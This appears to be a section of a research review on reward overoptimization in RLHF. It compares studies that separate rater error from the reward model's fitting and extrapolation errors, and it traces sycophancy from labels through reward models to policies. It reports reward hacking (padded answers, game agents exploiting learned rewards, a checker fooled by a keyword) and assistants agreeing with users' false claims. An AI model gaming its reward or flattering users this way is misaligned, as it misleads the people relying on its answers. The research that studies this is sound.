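Both Atari studies show that it matters which clips are labeled, but neither measures m. Measuring it would have required adding labels on the original clips until the reward model stopped improving, then measuring the remaining error. Each game had only a few thousand comparisons, so some of the loopholes may have come from fitting error on situations that appeared only once or twice in the clips.

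### Reweighting the labels already collected

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) study how much developers can gain by using existing labels differently, since new ones cost money. They observe that a reward model usually can't match raters' judgments everywhere. Training finds the best compromise for the reference policy's answers, which is generally not the best one for the optimized policy's answers, even with unlimited labels.

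For example, suppose a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. In 99% of the labelled pairs, raters compare answers of 100 and 200 words and choose the longer one 73% of the time. In the other 1%, they compare answers of 400 and 500 words and choose the shorter one 73% of the time. With unlimited labels, the model learns to add about 0.97 to the reward for every 100 words. If the policy then changes so that 99% of its pairs are answers of 400 and 500 words, the model still gives the longer answer a higher reward, although raters usually choose the shorter one.

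Importance weighting, a standard statistical method, corrects this by counting each labelled pair in proportion to how much more often it would occur now. The weight of a pair of answers a and b is

w = [π(a) × π(b)] / [π₁(a) × π₁(b)]

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the policy that produced the labelled answers. In the example, each pair of long answers gets a weight of 99 and each pair of short answers about 0.01. The refitted model subtracts 0.97 for every 100 words, which is the right direction for the policy's current answers.

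Ackermann and colleagues build this into RLHF in the following steps:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs as usual.
2. Train the policy against it on 100,000 sampled answers.
3. Compute the weight of every labelled pair under the new policy.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
5. Resume training the policy with the new reward model, and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

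They repeat steps 3 to 5 for as many rounds as they can afford.

#### The variance cost

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because a few pairs dominate it. With 10,000 labelled pairs in the length example, about 100 pairs of long answers carry 99% of the weight, so the new fit is roughly as precise as one from 102 ordinary pairs. Reweighting has reduced misfit but increased fitting error. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss in which the largest possible weight multiplies every term. Such bounds typically shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting a doubling of the largest weight takes about four times as many pairs.

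To limit the noise in their language-model experiments, they made the weights nearly equal. They first replaced the ratio's denominator with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raised the ratio to the power 0.001. No pair could then have a weight above 10^0.001, or about 1.0023, and a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely would still have a weight of about 0.90. The reweighted dataset was therefore not very different from the original.

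#### What the gains can be attributed to

The policies still improved. A gold reward model labelled 278,496 pairs, so rater error was zero. The same model also judged each policy's win rate, which is how often its answer beat a reference answer. On summaries of Reddit posts, a one-billion-parameter model's win rate averaged 62.9% with standard RLHF and 73.6% with three reward models in succession. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, for instance from 66.1% to 69.5%.

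Most of that improvement may have little to do with the reward model. In a separate set of single runs, Ackermann and colleagues added the changes one at a time:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
| Same reward model, KL penalty measured from the newer policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point of the KL penalty accounts for 7.9 points by itself. Correcting the reward model adds another 1.1 or 4.2 points, depending on the number of rounds. Across three runs of the main experiment, the standard deviation of the full method's win rate was 1.7 to 2.9 points, so a single run can't establish a difference of 1.1. Making the weights more unequal didn't clearly help either. The win rate was 74.3% with a power of 0.001 and 72.2% with a power of 0.03.

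These gains are weak evidence of the size of extrapolation error. The error could be smaller than the gains, because nearly equal weights can have corrected only a little and the penalty explains most of the improvement. It could also be larger, because reweighting can't supply information about answers unlike any in the labelled data. The best evidence for the mechanism itself comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of only four hidden units, where Ackermann and colleagues did not flatten the weights. The standard method stopped improving as its reward model lost accuracy on the policy's new actions, while the corrected method came close to the best policy in three rounds.

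In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also update the reward model without new labels. They feed the policy's internal states into it and retrain its final layers on the policy's own answers, treating the highest-scoring answer in each group as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. This raised win rates on the Reddit summaries by 6.3%. But if the reward model overrates a slick answer, the procedure labels that answer as the winner, so the gain doesn't measure how much extrapolation error the method removed.

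### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor predictor of how well it works in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models, called judges, to pick the better of two stories. They trained the judges on pairs of human-written stories labelled by a larger gold judge, then used the judges' preferences to train policies to write new stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the human-written pairs than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with the less accurate judges reached higher ratings from the gold judge.

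Training raised a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at 803, on a scale like chess ratings, and then fell to 501. At the same point in training, the policy that learned from the untrained judge was rated 542.

Raychev and colleagues didn't measure how often their judges agreed with the gold judge on stories the policies wrote, so they can't say whether the judges were less accurate on those stories. The two kinds of judge also differed both in how they were trained and in whether they reasoned. The gold judge learned from human-written stories, where it matched readers' votes 79% of the time, so its ratings of machine-written stories may contain extrapolation error too.

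*EvoRS* (2026) tracked reward hacking as policies changed. On writing tasks, hacking patterns became more common both with a fixed reward and with one whose scoring rubrics changed during training. They remained less common when the designers revised the whole reward system in response to the policy's outputs. Counting these patterns helps detect reward hacking but doesn't measure how much the reward overrates each answer.

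*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) comes closer to measuring the gap between reward and correctness, and reports that it didn't grow. The experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on questions with an answer key that the reward didn't use, and checked all 25,600 answers the policy gave in each run. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers. Leaving the original distribution therefore doesn't always make a reward model overrate outputs. The test was fairly mild, though, because 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training were all right or all wrong, and those groups gave the policy almost nothing to optimize. The average gap can also stay level if overrated and underrated answers offset each other.

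## Experiments that replace the human raters

Researchers can separate rater error from the other two errors by changing the source of the labels and keeping the rest of the training the same. In the cleanest version, a gold reward model supplies every label, so rater error is zero by definition. Any remaining overoptimization must come from fitting error, extrapolation error or both. Researchers can then add mistakes to the labels, or bring back human raters, and see what changes.

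### Overoptimization without rater error

In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, which had itself been trained on human judgments. They compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

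One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed two simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

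best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The gold reward here is the gain over the initial policy. The constants α and β depend on the optimization method and the proxy. α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly they shrink and reverse. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, it would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, and return to its starting level at 25 nats. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1).

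Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several on their data, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, and β fell as the proxies grew. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

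With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for a single pass and 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Longer training couldn't make up for the lack of information in the small dataset. Above about 2,000 comparisons, adding more raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization.

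#### What α and β measure

The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as regressional failure, which comes from selecting on noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal failure, which occurs on unfamiliar outputs.

Some of the downturn was fitting error, because more comparisons of the same kind reduced overoptimization, and by definition they can't reduce extrapolation error. This counts against reading the slope difference as fitting error and β as extrapolation error. The effect of proxy size is just as hard to assign. A larger proxy may be able to represent the gold model's scores more closely, which reduces the misfit in m − h, or it may learn more from the same labels, which reduces f − m. Larger proxies improved faster as data grew, so at least some of their advantage seems to come from learning more from the same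 labels.

#### Why the result doesn't make rater error small

The experiment shows that overoptimization can occur without rater error. It doesn't measure how much rater error real systems have, because the design sets that error to zero.

The riddle shows that this setup leaves out rater error. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about a pothole that lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge", so the pothole is the better answer within the experiment. Most people would say that the gold model is wrong. If so, its scores are h, and the difference between h and q is rater error. Treating the gold scores as h would not change any of the curves. With real raters, true quality could start to fall earlier than the gold curve suggests, or fall more steeply.

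### Consistent and inconsistent labellers

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on human feedback, compared three sources of labels. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and collected labels on pairs of its answers to 10,000 instructions. The labellers were:

- Crowdworkers who had passed a screening test.
- A pool of 13 simulated annotators, made by giving three OpenAI models different prompts. Dubois and colleagues flipped 25% of the pool's labels at random.
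- A single GPT-4 prompt, set to give its most probable answer each time.

Each labeller also judged the models trained on its labels, though the pool did so without the flips. A model's score was the share of 805 instructions on which its answer beat one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

With labels from the crowdworkers or the noisy pool, this win rate first rose and then fell as the learned reward increased. With the single GPT-4 prompt it didn't fall, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than reinforcement learning, in strong disagreement with the human results. The fall under human labels was clearer for some methods than for others. For best-of-n, the win rate under human labels was 51% at n = 16 and 50.7% at n = 1,024, a difference well within the margin of error.

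Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistency explained the difference between labellers. They measured it by how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. If every pair had a right answer and mistakes were independent, each figure would imply an error rate:

| Labeller | Disagreement with the majority | Implied error rate | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|
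| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 8% | No |
| Pool without flips | 0.26 | 20% | No |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 27% | Yes |
| Pool with 25% flips | 0.43 | 35% | Yes |

The implied rates are consistent, because flipping a quarter of the labels from a source with a 20% error rate makes 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35% of them wrong.

A further test with best-of-n suggested that the flips were the main cause of overoptimization. Adding them to the single GPT-4 prompt seemed to be enough to produce it, while using 13 annotators without flips was not. The effect was strongest when the 13 annotators and the flips were combined. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest that produced overoptimization.

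But they chose 25% for that reason, so the noisy pool's curve resembles the human one partly by design. The resemblance doesn't show that random mistakes in people's labels caused the overoptimization. The disagreement measure can't show this either, because it also counts differences in taste and misses errors that everyone shares.

Random flips add to fitting error. For close pairs, 10,000 labels with a quarter flipped carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. That is not far above the roughly 2,000 labels that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn anything. With 17.5% flipped, the equivalent is about 4,200 clean labels, and with 35% it is 900. The flips may therefore have had their effect simply by making the dataset effectively too small. Training on 2,500 clean labels would have tested this, but Dubois and colleagues report no such run.

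#### Human judges for every labeller

In one comparison, Dubois and colleagues had people judge policies trained on labels from all three sources:

| Source of the training labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| No reward model (starting policy) | 44% |
| Noisy pool | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

This comparison comes closer than the main experiment to separating random from systematic mistakes, because the pool and the single prompt were about equally far from human opinion. The noisy pool's majority verdict differed from the human majority on 35% of pairs, and the GPT-4 prompt's differed on 33%. Most of the 7 points between them is therefore probably due to noise. The crowdworkers were less consistent than GPT-4, yet their labels produced a policy that people liked better by 5 points. If human opinion is the standard, GPT-4's consistent departures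 from it are rater error, and they seem to have outweighed the benefit of its consistency.

These figures are rough because each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and Dubois and colleagues used a KL penalty ten times as strong for the human labels as for the simulated ones. The paper also gives only one result per policy, not a curve, so human evaluation might have shown overoptimization in the GPT-4-trained policy that GPT-4's evaluation did not.

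### Why clean labels gave different results

Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels, but Dubois and colleagues didn't in AlpacaFarm. The number of labels can't explain the difference, because AlpacaFarm had about a ninth as many comparisons as Gao and colleagues' main runs, which should have made overoptimization more likely.

The proxies are a more likely explanation. AlpacaFarm's proxy had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Gao and colleagues' largest, and larger proxies overoptimize less. AlpacaFarm also optimized over a smaller range, up to best-of-1,024 (5.9 nats) rather than best-of-60,000 (10 nats).

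*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to check both explanations. It focuses on combining reward models but also includes experiments that optimize against single ones. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these labels, either clean or with 25% flipped. They also trained 44-million-parameter proxies with 35% of the labels flipped.

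Coste et al. (2023) ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Overoptimization was hard to observe in that range with clean labels, so they flipped 25% of the labels to make it visible. With 35% flipped, single reward models still did worse than ensembles and overoptimized more. Their main proxies had only 44 million parameters, so proxy size can't fully explain why there was no decline with AlpacaFarm's clean labels.

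Clean labels did not always prevent overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on the same clean labels with different random seeds. Several were overoptimized under best-of-n, but the one with the highest test loss was not. An experimenter who trained only one proxy could have found overoptimization or missed it, depending on the seed.

The best explanation seems to be that noise moves the peak closer instead of creating it. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n shows how this could work. Suppose clean labels give α = 1 and β = 0.15. The gold score then peaks at 11.1 nats, which takes about 180,000 samples per prompt, and neither AlpacaFarm nor Coste and colleagues would have reached it. If noise lowers α to 0.8 and raises β to 0.2, the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and both would have seen the decline. (These values are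 only illustrative, since neither study fitted the formula to its results.)

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. A policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter proxy kept improving when the proxy's labels were clean, but its gold score fell late in training when 30% of the labels were flipped. The policy trained with flipped labels had also moved further from the reference policy, so part of the difference may be due to more optimization rather than a worse reward model.

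AlpacaFarm measured win rate against a fixed opponent, which may also have hidden a small decline. If an answer already loses, making it worse doesn't change the win rate, but it would lower the average gold score that Gao and colleagues used.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much their five proxies disagreed during reinforcement learning. Disagreement started much higher when 25% of the labels were flipped than when the labels were clean. When the policy optimized the proxies' average score, disagreement then grew about 2.5-fold with flipped labels and almost threefold with clean ones. So label noise makes the scores less certain even on familiar outputs, and moving away from those outputs adds uncertainty.

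Some of the resulting faults resemble those people often blame on raters. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single proxy named the right one, then repeated in sentence after sentence that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. Coste and colleagues think the proxy had learned to reward length regardless of content. The gold model gave such answers low scores, so a proxy can learn to reward padding even when the labeller doesn't.

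### Human labels on tasks with a known reward

Video games and simulated robot tasks have a true reward that doesn't depend on any labeller. Researchers can therefore train one model on human labels and another on labels computed from that reward, then evaluate both against the true reward.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on synthetic labels and compared the results with those from human labels. On eight simulated robot tasks, they compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels usually did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

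Random mistakes would produce about these ratios. By the flip formula for close pairs, labels that only match a clean set 40% smaller correspond to an 11% flip rate, and labels that are half as efficient correspond to 15%. Ibarz and colleagues later observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% in human labels on similar games. At 10%, labels carry about 64% as much information as clean ones, so random mistakes could account for most of the typical shortfall. Christiano and colleagues mention other possible causes, including inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling rates. Uneven rates can leave too many labels on one narrow part of the agent's experience, which is a problem of coverage rather than judgment.

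Human labels sometimes produced better results than synthetic ones. In the Ant task, where a four-legged robot learns to move, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and these labels significantly outperformed the synthetic ones. The task's own reward included a similar bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for learning. In Enduro, a racing game, the raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the actual score. Under the definition h − q, both preferences count as rater error because the raters' reward differed from the one that defined success. The error helped by giving the agent credit for steps towards the goal.

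Each human result came from a single run, while the synthetic results were averaged over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, labelled two of the robot tasks.

#### Separating mistakes from different goals

Ibarz and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate the errors. They listed four reasons why an agent might score poorly: the reward model fails to fit the labels, the agent fails to maximize the learned reward, the annotator makes mistakes, or the annotator wants something other than a high score. Synthetic labels remove the last two, so the difference between results with human and synthetic labels comes from annotators' mistakes and different goals.

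"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" trained agents on nine Atari games with 6,800 or 3,400 human labels, along with demonstrations from an expert player. Agents trained with human labels did better than those trained with synthetic labels in Beamrider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about the same in most of the other games.

To isolate the effect of mistakes, the researchers added wrong labels to the synthetic data at several rates. At the 5% to 10% error rate they had observed in human raters, wrong labels made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore don't seem to explain the poor results in Breakout and Pong.

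Comparing the learned rewards with the game scores suggested a better explanation. In Breakout and Pong, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the learned reward could make it worthwhile to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, which the score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Annotators also tried to encourage agents by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour.

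Annotators' random mistakes and their goals other than the game score both contributed to rater error in Montezuma's Revenge, and the different goals probably dominated in Breakout and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues don't quantify either contribution, and they had only one human run for each game and label schedule. The result also depends on treating the game score as true quality, and a designer who wanted an agent that stays alive might agree with the annotator instead.

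### What the substitutes leave out

The language-model experiments with added noise all flip labels at random, whereas real mistakes depend on the answers being compared. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, which is higher than any flip rate in these experiments. It describes learning from noise that depends on the item as an open problem.

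Automatic checkers are programs that reward a language model directly for correct answers, with no learned reward model between the labels and the policy. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of these programs and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one experiment they cover, by Lv and colleagues, randomly flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final maths score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. The policy couldn't learn to trigger these flips. In another, by Egashira and colleagues, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", which the policy could learn to write, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

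Careless raters may differ in a similar way from raters fooled by confident prose. If so, injecting 25% random noise greatly understates the effect of the same amount of rater error. The comparison is imperfect because a learned reward model might fail to learn a rare trigger or apply it too widely.

Not all models tolerate random flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a 30% flip rate in the experiments by Lv and colleagues. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a more realistic kind of error, replacing correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong ones. Qwen models tolerated this on up to 70% of maths and science questions, but on graph problems both Qwen and Llama models got worse when 50% of the answers were replaced.

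Not every systematic error is harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded ratings instead of binary choices. A systematic shift in the ratings barely changed accuracy on two benchmarks, while random noise steadily lowered it. On one benchmark, accuracy fell from 80.4% with a quarter of the labels corrupted to 53.2% with all of them corrupted. Such a shift is like a strict examiner marking everyone down, whereas a bias towards one kind of answer changes the ranking. The experiment measured only benchmark accuracy and didn't optimize a policy.

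#### Similar gold models and proxies

Gao and colleagues built their gold model and proxies from the same GPT-3 family. A proxy that resembles its gold model is likely to score unfamiliar answers similarly, so m − h may be smaller than it would be with people. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring to real settings. Coste and colleagues used different model families for the gold model and the proxies, as did Aouad and colleagues. This weakens the resemblance, but both are still language models trained on large amounts of text, and a person may object to an answer for reasons that neither model represents.

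#### The same judge for training and evaluation

When the same labeller is used for both training and evaluation, as in AlpacaFarm's main comparison, the results don't reveal its systematic mistakes. The AlpacaFarm policies that people judged are a partial exception, and the game experiments avoid the problem entirely.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a policy to write programs, using language models as judges during training and unit tests to measure whether the programs worked. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the test score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising, so evaluation by the same judge would have missed the decline. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the test score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached when the unit tests supplied the reward. There was only one run per judge. As with the automatic checkers, no reward model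 was trained on the judges' verdicts, so the experiment measures the harm done by the judges' own errors, without fitting error.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human evaluators found that ordinary reinforcement learning had improved the policy by step 79 but made it much worse by step 158, although the proxy reward kept rising. This confirms that overoptimization isn't just an artefact of gold models. The result doesn't show which error caused the decline, because the evaluators judged the outputs and not the labels. In a separate test, adding 15% label noise lowered the gold scores of every training method.

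| Study | What it varied | What it held fixed | What it could not separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Size of the proxy, dataset and policy; amount of optimization | Gold model; noiseless labels; rater error at zero | Fitting from extrapolation error; says nothing about the size of rater error |
| Dubois and colleagues | Labeller (people, noisy pool, GPT-4); flip rate | Starting model; 10,000 instructions | Random mistakes from taste and shared bias in human labels; labeller from judge in the main comparison |
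| Coste and colleagues | Flip rate (0%, 25%, 35%); size of the proxy and dataset | Gold model; policy size; maximum amount of optimization | The effect of noise from that of having fewer useful labels; random from systematic mistakes |
| *Two Minds Better Than One* | Flip rate (0% or 30%) | Proxy size; gold model | A worse reward model from a policy that had moved further |
| Christiano and colleagues | Human or synthetic labels; number of labels | Task; true reward; learning method | Mistakes from differing goals and uneven coverage |
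| Ibarz and colleagues | Human or synthetic labels; number of labels; rate of wrong labels | Games; demonstrations; true reward | The exact shares of mistakes and differing goals; fitting from extrapolation error |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Size of the judge | Task; policy; unit tests for evaluation | Errors of a learned reward model, since it had none |

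## Following a known rater bias through training

Researchers can also track a single bias through RLHF by measuring it in the raters' labels, the reward model's scores, and the policy's outputs before and after optimization. The stage at which the bias appears or grows indicates its source.

An opening compliment to the user adds nothing to an answer's quality, so an ideal judge would choose the version with the compliment 50% of the time. Suppose raters choose it 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and the reward model's scores imply 70%, a lead of 0.85. Rater error then accounts for 0.41 of the reward model's bias. The other 0.44 came from training the reward model, through fitting error, extrapolation error or both. If 20% of the reference policy's answers open with a compliment and nothing else affects the scores, optimization with τ = 0.5 raises that share to 58%. A reward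 model that matched the raters exactly would have raised it to 36%.

This subtraction requires raters and reward model to judge the same pairs, which few studies arrange.

### Sycophancy in the labels and the reward model

Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five with human feedback, so the study then examined that feedback.

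"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice with the others held fixed. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

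No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, though optimization under a weak KL penalty can magnify even a small effect. Some of the preference for agreement may not be an error, because the feature includes agreement with a user's true beliefs as well as false ones.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. That reward model had learned to score helpfulness from human judgments and harmlessness from AI judgments. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

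These figures do not show that a 6-point tilt in the labels grew into a 95% preference. Each sycophantic answer was the one that a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096, so the selection favoured whatever such models overrate. The crowdworkers compared sycophantic answers only with the fuller corrections, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95%. They were not experts and had no internet access, and they usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. People and the reward model therefore went wrong in similar places, as one would expect if the reward model had learned the raters' mistakes.

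Best-of-n sampling measured the reward model's contribution more cleanly. A policy instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each prompt. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An oracle that always prefers a truthful answer still picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. The reward model's scores account for the other 50 percentage points.

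The same reward model became less sycophantic after a small change to its input. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-n then selected fewer sycophantic answers, though still far more than with the oracle. Since the weights were the same, the reward model must have had some information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. This makes it less likely that the network was simply too weak to represent the difference between truthful and sycophantic answers.

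With an ordinary policy, optimization had mixed effects on mimicry, in which the assistant repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 samples reduced mimicry, but it increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Optimizing against a reward model that sometimes favours sycophancy can therefore make a policy more or less sycophantic.

### When optimization increases agreement

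In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what determines the direction. They assume that the reward model is trained on unlimited comparisons and can assign any score to any answer, and that optimization reaches the exact solution, which reweights the reference policy by exp(r/τ).

Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Let w stand for exp(r/τ), and let E mean an average over the reference policy's answers to one prompt. The reference policy's rate of agreement is E[A]. The optimized policy's rate is E[A·w]/E[w], so the change is

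E[A·w]/E[w] − E[A] = (E[A·w] − E[A]·E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(A, w) / E[w]

E[w] is always positive, so agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have larger weights on average than the rest. If a share p of answers agree, and the average weights are w₁ for agreeing answers and w₀ for the others, then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / E[w]

For example, suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers agree with the false claim and score 1, the rest score 0, and τ is 1. Agreement rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.718/1.344, or about 20 percentage points, to 40%. If the reference policy almost never agrees with the claim, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the same rewards have little effect unless optimization is strong.

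Under a strong KL penalty, exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, and the change is about p(1 − p)/τ times the difference in average reward, so the group with the higher average gains share. Under a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1, while 10% of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and at τ = 10 its share rises from 20% to 20.6%. At τ = 1, the corrections that score 5 gain so much weight that agreement falls to 4%.

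The labels come from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward for agreeing answers minus that for corrections equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. If 80% of agreeing answers beat corrections 65% of the time, and the other 20% are so bad that they win only 5% of the time, raters choose agreement in 53% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimization reduces agreement.

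#### The experiments

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They used question-answering prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

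They used these scores to divide the prompts into two groups and ran best-of-n on answers from a different model. The share of sycophantic answers rose with n on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had scored higher. This supports the part of the theory that connects rewards to behaviour. In a second comparison, a policy trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

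### Does sycophancy come from the preferences?

Shapira and colleagues' theory can't test their conclusion that sycophancy is "a feature of the preference distribution" and not a failure of reward modelling. The theory assumes unlimited labels and no limit on the scores a reward model can assign, so f equals m. When choices follow Bradley-Terry, m also equals h. Fitting error and extrapolation error are then both zero, so any sycophancy in the reward has to come from the raters.

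The experiments also don't show whether the 30% to 40% was inherited from raters or arose in training, because the reward models were trained on limited data and no raters judged the 128 answers. The three reward models gave similar figures, which could reflect a bias shared by their raters or a tendency that language models acquire in pretraining. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that the instructions may have changed the style of the answers, and that the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone.

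Better evidence comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had people and reward models judge the same pairs. Both chose the sycophantic version at similar rates, which fits the view that reward models learn this preference from raters. But they disagreed on 40.6% of the individual pairs, and choosing by coin flip would produce 50% disagreement. The similar overall rates are therefore weak evidence that the reward models had learned when people like agreement.

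Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with rules or supervision by models. But in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, general-purpose language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Measuring a reward model before and after it trains on a dataset shows what that dataset changed. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a public reward model, one of which had also trained on HH-RLHF. The reward for harmless text relative to harmful text rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so the preference for harmlessness came from the new labels. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so an auditor who had seen only the final model might have wrongly blamed the HH-RLHF raters for its remaining preference for eloquence.

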